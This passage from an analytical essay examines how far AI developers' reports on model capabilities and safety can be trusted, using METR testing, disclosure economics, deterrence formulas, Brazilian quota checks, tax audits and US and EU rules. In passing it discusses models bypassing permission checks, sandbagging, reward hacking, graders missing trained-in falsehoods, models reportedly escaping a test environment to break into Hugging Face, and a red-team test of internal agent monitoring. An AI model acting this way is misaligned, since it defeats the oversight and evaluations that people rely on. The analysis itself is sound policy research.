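provided the average stays well above the baseline *τ* and survives small changes in wording. The paper also separates latent capabilities, which better prompting or direct adjustment of the model's internal activity can bring out, from absent ones, which the model could acquire only through more training. A developer who reports a low score may have found either.

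A worked example with invented numbers shows how much the setup matters. Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous if it is more likely than not to break into a simulated company network. The model succeeds in 5% of attempts. If the test allows one attempt, the model is far below the threshold. If it allows 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%,

and the model is above it. The weights, which are the numbers that training has fixed, are identical in both tests. An attacker who can tell when a break-in has worked needs only one success. Better tools or a larger budget might also raise the 5%.

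The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, which is often untrue. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task (in skilled human working time) that the model is predicted to complete half the time. GPT-5's horizon is about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on roughly a third of them, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts would have helped mainly with the tasks that had mixed results.

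Those results also count against the objection. GPT-5 performed the same way in every run on two thirds of the tasks, so there was something stable to report. Water has a boiling point even though it varies with pressure, but a statement of the boiling point is incomplete unless it gives the pressure. Similarly, "the model cannot do X" is incomplete unless it gives the conditions.

Take the claim "The model cannot break into a well-defended company network." A testable version might read:

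> With its safeguards off and no further training, this version of the model breaks into fewer than 6% of simulated company networks of the kind described when given a terminal, standard security software, 20 attempts per network and ten million tokens per attempt.

A developer could support this claim by trying to break into 50 such networks and failing every time. If 6% of them could be broken into, all 50 attempts would fail less than 5% of the time. One successful break-in would leave the evidence too weak to support the 6% figure, and the developer could commit in advance to withdrawing the claim if that happened.

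McCaslin and colleagues ask developers for most of these details, including the exact version, the safeguards active during the test, the elicitation methods and the results that would "rule in" or "rule out" the capability. The safeguards matter because testing only the protected model makes it look less dangerous than it would be once someone gets around them. The words "no further training" are reasonable if the developer keeps the weights to itself, but if anyone can download the weights, the phrase excludes something an attacker could easily do.

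Propensities depend on the situation even more directly. Suppose a model works around permission checks in 1% of the tasks where a check blocks it. If checks block 1% of the developer's tasks, the overall rate there is 0.01%. For a customer whose tasks are blocked half the time, the rate would be 0.5%, fifty times as high. A developer that published only its own rate would mislead the customer, even though that rate was accurate.

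The model has a similar problem when it reports on itself. It may have no terminal during a chat, and its report can't account for tools or extra training that someone gives it later. "I can't do that" may be true in the chat but false when the same weights run with more tools.

### What a success proves and a failure does not

A developer can show that its model can do something by finding one setup in which it works. If the developer says the model cannot do it, without naming conditions, the claim covers every setup anyone might try, so no number of failed tests can establish it.

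The success has to be genuine, because a model can guess the answer to a multiple-choice question or get the score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. METR uses software and human reviewers to check for reward hacking before it counts a run. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) separates tasks a model solves reliably from those it solves by a "lucky guess", based on its probability of success with a given amount of computing. Where the danger is great, though, even an unreliable ability may be enough to cause concern. A model that designs a working weapon once in a hundred attempts is still a problem if the user can recognise the design that works.

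Failures are weaker evidence of inability than they look. METR normally runs each task six times. A model that fails all six could still have a success rate as high as 39% on that task, since a model with that rate would fail six times in a row about 5% of the time. Sixty straight failures would lower the limit to about 5%, and 3,000 would lower it to about 0.1%. These limits apply only to the setup tested. If the prompt is poor, extra runs give a more precise estimate of how the model performs with that prompt, and if the model is sandbagging, they measure how consistently it sandbags. A failure may also have nothing to do with ability. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists ambiguous wording and errors in reading the model's answer among the causes, and warns against treating a single failed item as a diagnosis.

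### The case for checking from outside

Most of the reasons legislators had for no longer requiring outside proof of gender identity do not apply to AI. An expert report on gender identity largely restates the applicant's account, whereas a tester can give a model a task and see whether the model completes it. Nobody has to answer intimate questions, and unless models have interests of their own, the test humiliates no one. Testing requires money and access, and a developer may have trade secrets to protect, but contracts can deal with much of that. These differences are a reason to check AI developers more than people who declare their gender at a registry, even if both are equally honest.

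Outside testing is also practical. METR chooses software to connect the model to its tools, tests the setup on a small set of tasks, and then launches about a thousand runs on a larger set. Human reviewers examine suspicious runs, and METR checks whether the model had enough tokens. This typically takes at least one to two weeks, which is a modest delay for a product that millions of people may use.

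The results are better evidence of what a model can do than of what it can't. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported that the abilities models need for AI research and development are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. A test can show an upper limit only if it includes tasks the model fails. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) acknowledged that the tasks behind METR's original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less, and by May METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the November update added more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones.

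Harder tasks are expensive to make. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* considers a set of 50 new tasks that each take a person 32 hours. Having two specialists complete each one would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars, before counting design work. Testers can get more out of old tests by reading the transcripts, which record how a model worked. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found that transcripts still held information about capability after models had come close to the maximum score. In some domains, the model's reasoning and tool use held this information, but its messages added none. Testers can use this method only if the developer lets them see the reasoning.

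Some important abilities can't be scored against known answers. Newsroom America reported that METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and that its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Newer models such as Opus 5.5 were nevertheless "borderline above the bar", while those from a year earlier were clearly below it. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such work to remain difficult to establish. This kind of check depends on expert judgement, as the old gender assessments did, but the experts are judging work that other experts can read for themselves.

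Even a measured ability may not carry over to other work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons projected from benchmark scores with in-house figures from two AI companies, at an 80% success rate. The projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Real tasks are messier than test tasks, so a developer that relied on benchmarks alone could overstate what its model does for customers. The horizons are also imprecise. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the speed of improvement hardly changed under different assumptions. But if the human completion times were systematically wrong by as much as people usually differ, each horizon would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is a serious problem for any rule that applies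 above a fixed number of hours.

These weaknesses limit what outside tests can prove, but they do not give the developer's word more weight, because the developer faces the same difficulties when it tests the model itself. It does know more about how the model was trained and what happened in earlier tests. When METR assessed GPT-5 before its release, it used an AI system to review the model's reasoning and concluded that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. It also gave OpenAI a checklist of questions. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says the answers made it more confident that its measurements were not misleading, so its confidence rested partly on the word of the company that wanted to release the model.

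## What does the declarer gain from a false report?

OpenAI's reassuring answers to METR may well have been true, but METR could learn only a limited amount from them, because a company with something to hide would have wanted to give the same answers. How much people can learn from a statement depends partly on what the declarer would gain if it were false but believed. Economists have worked out how this affects communication, and records from a Brazilian university and from tax authorities give some idea of what happens when declarers gain from misreporting.

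### When an unchecked statement still informs

A statement is "cheap talk" if the speaker gives up nothing to make it, nobody can check it and lying carries no penalty. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who has private information and a receiver whose response to the sender's message affects them both. The sender reveals only the rough range in which the truth lies, and the receiver does better when the two have more similar interests.

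Suppose a model's danger lies somewhere between 0 and 100, every value is equally likely, and only the developer knows the true one. The regulator wants the strictness of its restrictions, measured on the same scale, to match the danger, while the developer wants it 10 points lower. If the regulator took exact numbers at face value, the developer would understate the danger by 10 points, and the regulator would soon stop believing exact numbers.

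The developer and the regulator can still communicate with two rough categories, "low" for anything below 70 and "high" for anything above. The regulator responds to each with the middle of its range, so "low" leads to restrictions of 35 and "high" to restrictions of 85. A developer whose model has a danger of 65 wants restrictions of 55 and declares "low", because 55 is closer to 35 than to 85. If the danger is 75, the developer wants 65, which is closer to 85 than to 35, so it declares "high", and neither developer would gain by lying.

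The number of workable categories depends on how far apart the developer's and regulator's interests are. If the developer wanted restrictions only 2 points lower than the regulator did, they could use up to five categories. If the developer wanted them 25 or more points lower, it would always declare "low" and the regulator would learn nothing.

In the example, "low" covers 70 points and "high" only 30, so admitting to "high" is more informative than claiming "low". OpenAI's declaration that GPT-6 Astra had reached the critical level for cyber capabilities is believable for a similar reason, since a lower rating would have been more convenient. But this reason is weaker than it looks, because a company can also profit from advertising its model's capabilities.

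The theory also helps explain why a registry can often rely on declarations it doesn't check. An applicant and the German state usually both want an entry that fits the person. A false entry brings most people no benefit and a good deal of inconvenience. Interests diverge mainly in special situations, such as a wartime call-up or, as critics point out, an upcoming prison sentence.

### What a declaration of safety is worth

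Decisions about AI models are often closer to a yes or no than to a scale from 0 to 100. A reader can use Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new information, to work out how much the word "safe" should change their belief.

Suppose 10% of models are dangerous. Let *m* be the share of dangerous models that developers nevertheless declare safe, and assume that they declare every safe model safe. The probability that a model is dangerous, given that its developer has called it safe, is

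0.10 × *m* / (0.10 × *m* + 0.90).

If every developer says "safe" whatever it knows, *m* is 1 and the risk stays at 10%, so the reader learns nothing from the report. If developers misreport only a fifth of the dangerous models, *m* is 0.2 and the risk falls to about 2.2%. For example, if 100 out of 1,000 models are dangerous, developers call 20 of those safe, along with the 900 that really are. Of the 920 models reported safe, 20 are therefore dangerous.

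Whether 2.2% is low enough depends on how bad it is to accept a false statement compared with refusing a true one. At a risk of 10%, accepting the statement is the better choice only if the first mistake is less than nine times as bad as the second. At 2.2%, it can be up to 45 times as bad. If it is 999 times as bad, accepting is better only if developers misreport fewer than about one in 110 dangerous models.

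Errors also count towards *m*. If every developer is honest but their tests miss a fifth of the dangerous models, the risk is again 2.2%. Removing the gain from misreporting can't bring the risk below the level caused by test errors.

Developers can also influence the result without saying anything false, because they usually choose the test. Suppose that safe models always pass, that a regulator accepts any model with a risk below 5%, and that the developer has to publish the result of whatever test it picks. If 47% of dangerous models also passed the test, the risk among the models that pass would be just under 5%, so the regulator would accept them all. It would do so even if it knew exactly how lenient the test was, because its only alternative would be to refuse hundreds of safe models. A developer that wants to release as many models as possible therefore has a reason to test no more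 strictly than it must.

### What silence reveals when claims are provable

The opposite of cheap talk is a market where people can prove their claims. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller with a closed box that could hold 100 apples. The seller can stay silent or be vague but can't lie, because the buyer will count the apples afterwards. If the seller promises at least six apples, the buyer should conclude that the box holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. By the same reasoning, the buyer should conclude that a box with no label is empty. A seller who understands this will label every box that isn't empty with the exact number of apples.

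Economists call this process unravelling. Sellers with the best goods disclose first, which lowers the average quality of those who stay silent. The next best then have a reason to disclose, and so on until only the worst stay silent. Milgrom (1981) reached the same result in *Good News and Bad News* for a salesman who can withhold any of his data but not falsify it. The buyer assumes that whatever is missing is bad, so the salesman does best to reveal everything.

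This argument depends on several conditions that AI developers often don't meet. If they did, regulators would hardly need to require disclosure, because developers with safe models would prove their models were safe, and readers would assume that any developer who stayed silent had an unsafe one.

Good news sets a declarer apart only if the declarer can prove it. The developer of a harmless model cannot set itself apart as clearly as a seller with a full box of apples can, because no test can show that a model lacks a capability under all conditions.

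Readers also have to know that the developer has the information. Suppose again that 10% of models are dangerous and that a single test would show whether a model is, but only half of developers have run it and outsiders can't tell which half. Out of 1,000 developers, 450 have found their models safe and publish the results. The other 550 stay silent. Of these, 50 ran the test and found their models dangerous, while 500 never ran it and don't know that 50 of their models are dangerous. A silent developer's model therefore has a 100 in 550, or 18%, chance of being dangerous. That is higher than 10% but far from certain, so developers can stay silent about bad results without revealing that they have them.

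A law that made developers publish every result they have would expose those 50. It would also give developers a reason not to run the test, because a developer without a result has nothing to publish. Legislators who want the information have to require the test as well as publication.

A developer may also have a good reason to leave out details of a biology test. The details might help someone make a weapon, which is why McCaslin and colleagues recommend withholding them, or they might help a competitor. Once readers accept such reasons, a developer with bad results can use them too. For example, Anthropic redacted its figures on how much AI speeds up its own research. A sceptical reader can suspect that the figures are unwelcome, but the redaction alone doesn't prove it.

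Disclosing more than readers can absorb creates another problem. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts, and found that the salesman presents the most favourable ones. The buyer's best response is to assume that everything left out is no better than the weakest fact presented. Suppose a developer has run 40 tests of its safeguards, and readers have time for five. If the safeguards stopped 90% of attacks in the worst of those five, readers should assume that they stopped 90% or fewer in each of the other 35, possibly far fewer. The same problem can arise when a long system card includes all 40 results, since most readers will look only at those the developer puts in the summary.

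Readers must also be suspicious enough, and experiments suggest that they often aren't. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a game in which a sender could disclose or withhold private information. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, but many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback on how their guesses had turned out. Readers of system cards get very little such feedback, because a developer releases only a few major models a year and a serious misreport could take a long time to surface.

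Sellers outside the laboratory also often fail to disclose voluntarily, as Dranove and Jin (2010) found in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a review of evidence mainly from healthcare, education and finance. Silence about how an AI model does on a test is therefore some evidence that it does badly, and stronger evidence if the test is cheap to run, standard and harmless to publish.

Grossman also considered goods whose quality nobody can verify even after the sale. A car's build quality is hard to prove, for example, but the seller can offer a warranty because a breakdown is easy to see. Buyers should be suspicious of a seller who offers less than full cover. An AI developer could similarly accept liability for harm its model causes instead of trying to prove that the model is safe. But in Grossman's model the chance of a breakdown depends only on the quality of the product, whereas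 harm from an AI model also depends on what its users do. A warranty is also limited by what the company can pay, so it is least useful against the largest disasters.

### How large a penalty has to be

If misreporting pays, an authority can try to make it unprofitable. Let *b* be what the declarer gains from a misreport that goes undetected, and let *p* now stand for the probability of detection. On detection, the declarer loses the gain and pays a fine *F*. A misreport then brings *b* with probability 1 − *p* and costs *F* with probability *p*, so its expected value is

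(1 − *p*)*b* − *pF*.

An honest report brings neither the gain nor the fine. Honesty pays if the expected value of a misreport is below zero, which means that

*F* > *b*(1 − *p*) / *p*.

Suppose a company could earn an extra $100 million by understating a danger and releasing its model a month earlier. To deter this, the fine has to exceed $100 million if the chance of detection is 50%, $900 million if it is 10%, and $9.9 billion if it is 1%. The formula leaves out harm to the public because a declarer who cares only about money compares its own gain with its own expected loss. That harm does matter in deciding how much effort to spend on preventing misreports.

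A declarer who keeps the gain after detection is harder to deter, because the fine then has to exceed *b*/*p*, or $1 billion in the example. An AI company could easily keep its gain, since many of the customers it wins through an early release may stay after a regulator discovers the misreport.

A company also can't pay a fine larger than its assets, and laws on AI developers cap penalties. If the largest possible fine is *F*, the formula implies that an authority can deter a misreport only if the probability of detecting it, *p*, exceeds *b*/(*b* + *F*). For example, if the largest possible fine is $400 million and the gain is $100 million, the authority has to detect more than one misreport in five.

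High fines are dangerous if the check sometimes flags truthful reports as false. Suppose it catches 10% of misreports but also flags 5% of truthful reports. Honest declarers then face an expected fine too, which reduces the advantage of honesty, so the fine has to exceed $1.8 billion instead of $900 million. At that level, honest declarers lose $90 million each on average, and some would stop making declarations. Raising the fine therefore makes sense only if the check is considerably more likely to flag a false report than a truthful one.

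The formula also assumes that the declarer has no objection to lying as such. Much of the economic theory assumes either that people can withhold information but never lie, or that lying itself has no downside for them. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* assumes that people can lie but that lying itself has a downside. This might be a bad conscience or, for a company, the risk that employees resign in protest. If avoiding that downside were worth $50 million to the company in the example, a fine of just over $400 million would be enough. But an outsider can't easily observe how much a declarer dislikes lying, so it would be risky to set fines that rely on a strong dislike.

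Training can create a similar incentive in a model. Suppose graders give no points for an honest but disappointing answer and one point for a pleasing falsehood they don't notice. If they notice one falsehood in ten, they have to deduct more than nine points for each one they notice for honesty to score better on average. Even then, training may produce falsehoods that graders notice less often, which would make the deduction too small again.

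### Racial quotas at a Brazilian university

Changing a register entry rarely brings a material benefit, so the gender laws offer little evidence on how people respond to such a benefit. Brazil's university quotas offer more, because federal universities charge no tuition and are highly selective, which makes a place valuable. *Racial and income-based affirmative action in higher education admissions* (Zeidan, Almeida and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2012 law that reserves half of the places for students from public schools. Within that half, the law sets aside places for students from poorer families and for those who identify as black, mixed-race or indigenous.

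For several years, candidates could qualify for the racial quotas on their word alone. Santos (2021), in *Comissões de Heteroidentificação Étnico-Racial*, notes that the quota law has no penalty for false declarations, although a separate law on quotas for civil service jobs does, and that universities carried out almost no checks between 2013 and 2016. Both *F* and *p* in the formula were therefore close to zero, and only conscience and the opinion of fellow students discouraged misreporting.

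The pressure for checks came largely from supporters of the quotas. *Seeing Race Like a State* (Moraes Silva, Daflon and Giraut, 2023) reports that black student groups and parts of the wider black movement suspected that people society regards as white were exploiting Brazil's fluid racial categories. In Germany, by contrast, organisations representing people who use the law oppose further checks. One reason for the difference may be that university places are limited, so a false declaration can take a place from somebody the quota was meant for. Changing one person's register entry takes nothing from the next applicant.

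In 2018, the Federal University of Rio Grande do Sul (UFRGS) introduced a committee to check candidates' declarations that they were black or mixed-race. The committee judged candidates mainly by phenotype (visible features such as skin colour). *Racial Heteroidentification Committees for Admission to Federal Universities* (Batista and Figueiredo, 2020) reports the first year's results.

| Stage, 2018 | Candidates |
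|---|---|
| Summoned to the committee | 1,330 |
| Stayed away | 285 |
| Assessed | 1,045 |
| Refused | 357 |
| Approved after appeal | 52 |
| Approved in total | 740 |
| Admitted | 436 |

The university had admitted 1,117 students through these quotas in 2017, so the number fell by 61% in a year, although it offered 1,535 places both times. There are several reasons to doubt that this drop proves most of the earlier declarations were false.

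On a rough calculation, the committee's refusals and the absences explain only about half of the fall. Of the 740 candidates the committee approved, 304 did not enrol. Approval settled only the question of race, and candidates still had to meet other conditions, such as having attended a public school. If the committee had approved all 1,330 people it summoned and the same share, about 59%, had enrolled, the university would have admitted about 784, still 333 fewer than the year before.

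Deterrence may explain part of the rest. Batista and Figueiredo point out that many people knew about the committee in advance, which may have discouraged some from applying through the quota. But the number of qualified applicants also varies from year to year, and the university may have applied its other conditions differently. A comparison of two years at one university cannot separate these causes.

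The 285 absences are ambiguous too. Batista and Figueiredo suggest that these candidates reconsidered their claim to be black before they had to face the committee. Some probably did, but others may have accepted a place elsewhere, been unable to travel or disliked the idea of strangers examining their appearance. The last group would resemble the truthful applicants whom Germany's expert reports used to deter.

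A refusal shows that the committee and the candidate disagreed, not that the candidate lied. They may have meant different things by the same word. The Brazilian census category *pardo*, usually translated as "brown" or "mixed-race", has no sharp boundary. A candidate with a black grandparent and light skin could sincerely identify as *pardo* and still fail a test based on appearance. Even Frei David dos Santos, a leading advocate of racial quotas who warned of fraud, said in 2015 that some candidates misunderstood the category because they thought ancestry was enough.

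Most committees have since come to judge candidates by appearance. Moraes Silva and colleagues found that 34 of the 35 federal universities with permanent committees used this criterion in 2020, and only 11 also considered other evidence, such as documents or written statements. During the first year at UFRGS, the university decided to accept evidence of features going back to a candidate's grandparents, and black student groups occupied the rector's office for eight days in protest. The agreement that followed allowed ancestry only as a supplement to the candidate's own appearance. The same declaration, made just as honestly, could therefore pass under one version of the rule and fail under another.

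Outside observers also disagree among themselves. *Perceptions of Race in the Labor Market* (Sant'Anna, Sardoschau and Schmeißer, 2026) compares several records of race for 330,000 Brazilian workers who had stood for political office. The employer's record differed from the worker's own declaration in more than 20% of cases, and different employers disagreed about the same worker in about 20%. Among people with the same skin tone, employers were 10 percentage points more likely to classify someone as white if that person had graduated from university than if they had not finished secondary school.

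A committee set up for the purpose takes more care than employers filling in a form, so its error rate may well be lower. Still, given these figures, we cannot treat the 34% refusal rate at UFRGS as a rate of misreporting. The appeals committee reversed 52 of the 357 refusals, or about one in seven, after looking at photographs and documents.

A benefit can also change what people declare without making them dishonest. Francis and Tannuri-Pianto (2013), in *Endogenous Race in Brazil*, studied students at a university that had recently adopted racial quotas, and divided them into five groups by skin tone. After the quotas began, students in the two darkest groups were less likely to call themselves white. Those in the second-darkest group were more likely to call themselves *pardo* (brown), and those in the darkest group *preto* (black).

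The quotas were plausibly meant to help these students. Some may have avoided a stigmatised category and accepted it once it brought recognition or a benefit. Others may have changed their answer only to get a place. If declarations change after a benefit is introduced, this shows that people respond to the benefit, but not that the new answers are less true than the old ones.

Santos nevertheless concludes that the committees work, because they stop fraud and discourage attempts at it. The UFRGS figures fit that conclusion, and it would be surprising if nobody had exploited a valuable benefit with no checks or penalties. But the figures don't show how much fraud there was, or how many truthful candidates lost a place because of the check. To measure misreporting, researchers would need to know what candidates believed about themselves when they applied.

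An audit of AI developers could produce similarly ambiguous results. If outside experts reject a developer's claim that its model falls short of CB-2, the developer may have misreported, or it may disagree with the experts about what it takes to replace a world-leading specialist. A precise threshold reduces this ambiguity, and an authority needs one before it can fairly punish anyone for a false report.

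### Income that somebody else reports too

Income tax also begins with a person's own declaration, but income is usually less ambiguous than race. Tax authorities can audit randomly chosen returns, which gives a better picture of misreporting than cases that someone had a reason to investigate.

*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment run with the Danish tax authority on more than 40,000 taxpayers. In the first year, auditors thoroughly examined the returns of half the taxpayers and did not audit the other half. The next year, the authority sent some taxpayers a letter saying it would audit them, told others they had a 50% chance of an audit, and sent a third group no letter. The audits and letters were assigned at random, so differences between the groups show their effects.

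The auditors found substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer reported, but almost none on income that employers, banks or other third parties had also reported to the tax authority. Both the earlier audits and the letters led people to declare more of their self-reported income, but neither affected income with a third-party record. Most Danes who declared their wages correctly had little opportunity to misreport them, so their accuracy is weak evidence of how they would behave without that record.

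American figures show a similar pattern. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) projected that taxpayers failed to pay $696 billion of their 2022 taxes on time. The table shows its estimates of how much income individuals misreport, based on audits of 2014 to 2016 returns.

| What the IRS receives from others | Typical income | Share misreported |
|---|---|---|
| Full reports, with tax withheld in advance | Wages | 1% |
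| Full reports, no tax withheld | Interest, dividends, pensions | 6% |
| Some reports | Capital gains, partnership income | 15% |
| Few or no reports | Small businesses, rents, farms | 55% |

The last figure is partly an estimate of what auditors missed, because even a thorough audit doesn't find all the cash a business took in. Unlike the Danish letters, this comparison is also between groups that differ in other ways. Someone who wants to hide income, for example, may choose to run a small business because it makes hiding income easier. Some of the misreporting is error, since a shopkeeper's accounts are more complicated than a payslip. Still, the difference between 1% and 55% is too large for error and differences in personality alone to explain.

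The deterrence formula helps explain it. The IRS audits fewer than 1% of individual returns. If random audits were the only way to detect misreports, *p* would be below 1% and the fine would have to be more than 99 times the gain, but the American penalty for civil tax fraud is 75% of the unpaid tax. However, a computer can compare every declared wage with the employer's report. If that raises *p* to 95%, any fine above about 5% of the gain is enough to deter misreporting.

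There are few independent records against which to check AI developers' statements. A cloud company knows how much computing power a developer rented, and customers can report what a model did after its release. Neither reveals an unwelcome result from a test that the developer ran in private. Outside testers such as METR can produce their own evidence about a model's abilities, but they usually depend on the developer for access.

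That dependence matters because a third-party record is less reliable when the third party has less reason to be accurate. Most employers gain little when one of their workers pays less tax. Dranove and Jin describe a conflict of interest in finance, where stock analysts rated companies whose shares their own firms were being paid to sell.

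## Judging a developer's report on its own model

Readers of a system card rarely have a third-party record to compare it with, so they depend on the developer's honesty and care, and on whatever the law does to encourage both. Since 2025, rules in California, New York and the European Union have set out what developers of the most advanced models must declare and the penalties they can face for false statements.

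### What developers declare, and to whom

Developers published system cards and safety frameworks voluntarily before California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (California Legislature, *California SB 53*, 2025) made such reporting compulsory for companies with yearly revenue above $500 million. A safety framework explains how a company will handle dangerous capabilities in all its models, including the thresholds it tests for, such as Anthropic's CB-2. The companies covered by the act must publish a framework and follow it. With each new frontier model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside evaluators, all of which a system card can contain. About every three months, they also send a state office a confidential summary of the risks from using their models internally.

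The law covers only models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer, including some that advanced the frontier. If California counts operations the same way, its rule against false statements does not cover those models' system cards. A state department has until 1 January 2027 to recommend whether to change the definition.

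New York's RAISE Act takes effect on the same day. The governor signed the final version in March, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, closely follows California's law but also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with a new state office. That statement covers the company's owners, addresses and contact people, but not the dangers of its models. Illinois has also passed a law on frontier AI, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two.

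In the European Union, providers of general-purpose models can follow a voluntary code of practice to meet their duties under the AI Act. They may also demonstrate compliance in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Governance* (2025) says that companies that sign the code agree to base each release decision on whether the risks are acceptable and to assign responsibility for those risks at every level of the organisation.

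An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the US federal government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported that by early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

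| Regime | Who signs | Who checks | Maximum cost of a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | No named officer | Nobody routinely; the Attorney General can sue | $1 million per violation |
| New York, from January 2027 | No named officer; the company lists contact people | A state office receives filings; the Attorney General can sue | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
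| EU AI Act | The company, if it joins the code | The European Commission, which can demand documents and test models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| US voluntary framework | Not public | The federal government, through early access | Not public |

An early draft of the California Legislature's *SB 1047* (2024) would have required a developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to certify compliance every year under penalty of perjury. The governor vetoed the bill and later signed the narrower law. A personal signature matters because the officer who signs would risk a criminal conviction, while most of the profit from a misreport goes to the company. But an officer who relies on other people's test results could often truthfully claim not to have known that the report was false.

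The two state laws ban "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, but exempt statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. The exemption roughly separates errors from misreports, so a developer that skipped an easy test would have trouble using it. The ban applies to every developer of a frontier model, but only large developers can be fined for breaking it.

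The European fine covers negligence as well as intent. In the European Commission's *Article 101*, the clause on misleading information appears alongside the duty to answer the Commission's requests, which suggests that the clause covers only information given in response to those requests. If so, a false sentence in a public system card would lead to a fine only if it also broke another provision of the Act.

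Europe has given its regulator more means to check developers' reports than California has. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) advised the state to "trust but verify" and recommended outside evaluation and protection for whistleblowers. The legislature later protected whistleblowers but left outside evaluation optional, so a developer only has to disclose how much of it took place. The European Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

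Those powers are too new to have a track record. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report by the Chinese business news service Yicai, the EU lawmaker Brando Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. Benifei had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament.

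### Which way a developer is tempted to misreport

A developer's incentives differ from one claim to the next, even within the same system card.

| Misreport | What the developer gains | How outsiders could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Overstating a useful capability | Sales and investment | Customers and independent testers try the model within days |
| Understating a dangerous capability | An earlier release with fewer restrictions | Specialists test the model with its safeguards off, if the developer lets them |
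| Overstating safeguards | Sales of a model that it admits is dangerous | Researchers and attackers try to break the public safeguards; internal ones are out of their reach |
| Overstating a dangerous capability | Prestige and attention | Specialists test the model, if the developer gives them access |

A developer is least likely to get away with exaggerating how well its model writes code, because so many people will soon try the model. Its claims about danger and internal safeguards deserve more suspicion, since it controls most of the access anyone would need to disprove them. Such claims can also be wrong without any intent to mislead. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic had allowed the exercise, so it was presumably not trying to hide them.

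Rein's test appears in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026), which argues that developers have "only weak incentives to mislead" in their reports. The paper's reason is that California requires companies to publish how they assess and reduce risk, which gives regulators a written record to use if a safety claim later turns out to be false.

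A written record makes a misreport riskier. California strengthens that record by requiring a company that redacts a document to explain why and to keep the full version for five years, so an investigator could later compare the two. But the record only helps once somebody has a reason to doubt it, and Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could understate risks if no outsider can check its report. They also say developers may be reluctant to disclose weak safeguards or inadequate internal processes because doing so could damage their reputation, which gives them an incentive to mislead.

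Experience in other industries suggests that a record can go unused for a long time. McCaslin and colleagues recall that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug came off the market. Drug companies already answered to a regulator that reviewed their trials, whereas AI developers in California have no equivalent regulator.

Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, take the opposite view to Charnock and colleagues. They argue that self-evaluation is structurally incapable of ensuring safety because companies design their tests to confirm that a product is ready to launch. They point out that in aviation, a manufacturer's word isn't enough to establish that an aircraft is safe. Their conclusion is too strong if it means that developers' reports are worthless, since OpenAI did report a critical cyber rating for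 GPT-6 Astra. But one inconvenient admission doesn't show how often companies leave out bad news that is easier to hide.

### What the fines can deter

Under the deterrence formula, a misreport with a gain of *b* and a fine of *F* is unprofitable only if the chance of detection exceeds *b*/(*b* + *F*). The table assumes a gain of $100 million and, for the European fine, a company with a worldwide turnover of $20 billion. In the last column, the company keeps its gain after detection, so the chance must exceed *b*/*F*.

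| Largest fine | Detection needed if the company loses the gain | Detection needed if it keeps the gain |
|---|---|---|
| California, $1 million | 99.0% | Even certain detection is not enough |
| New York, later violation, $3 million | 97.1% | Even certain detection is not enough |
| Earlier version of California's bill, $10 million | 90.9% | Even certain detection is not enough |
| EU, $600 million | 14.3% | 16.7% |

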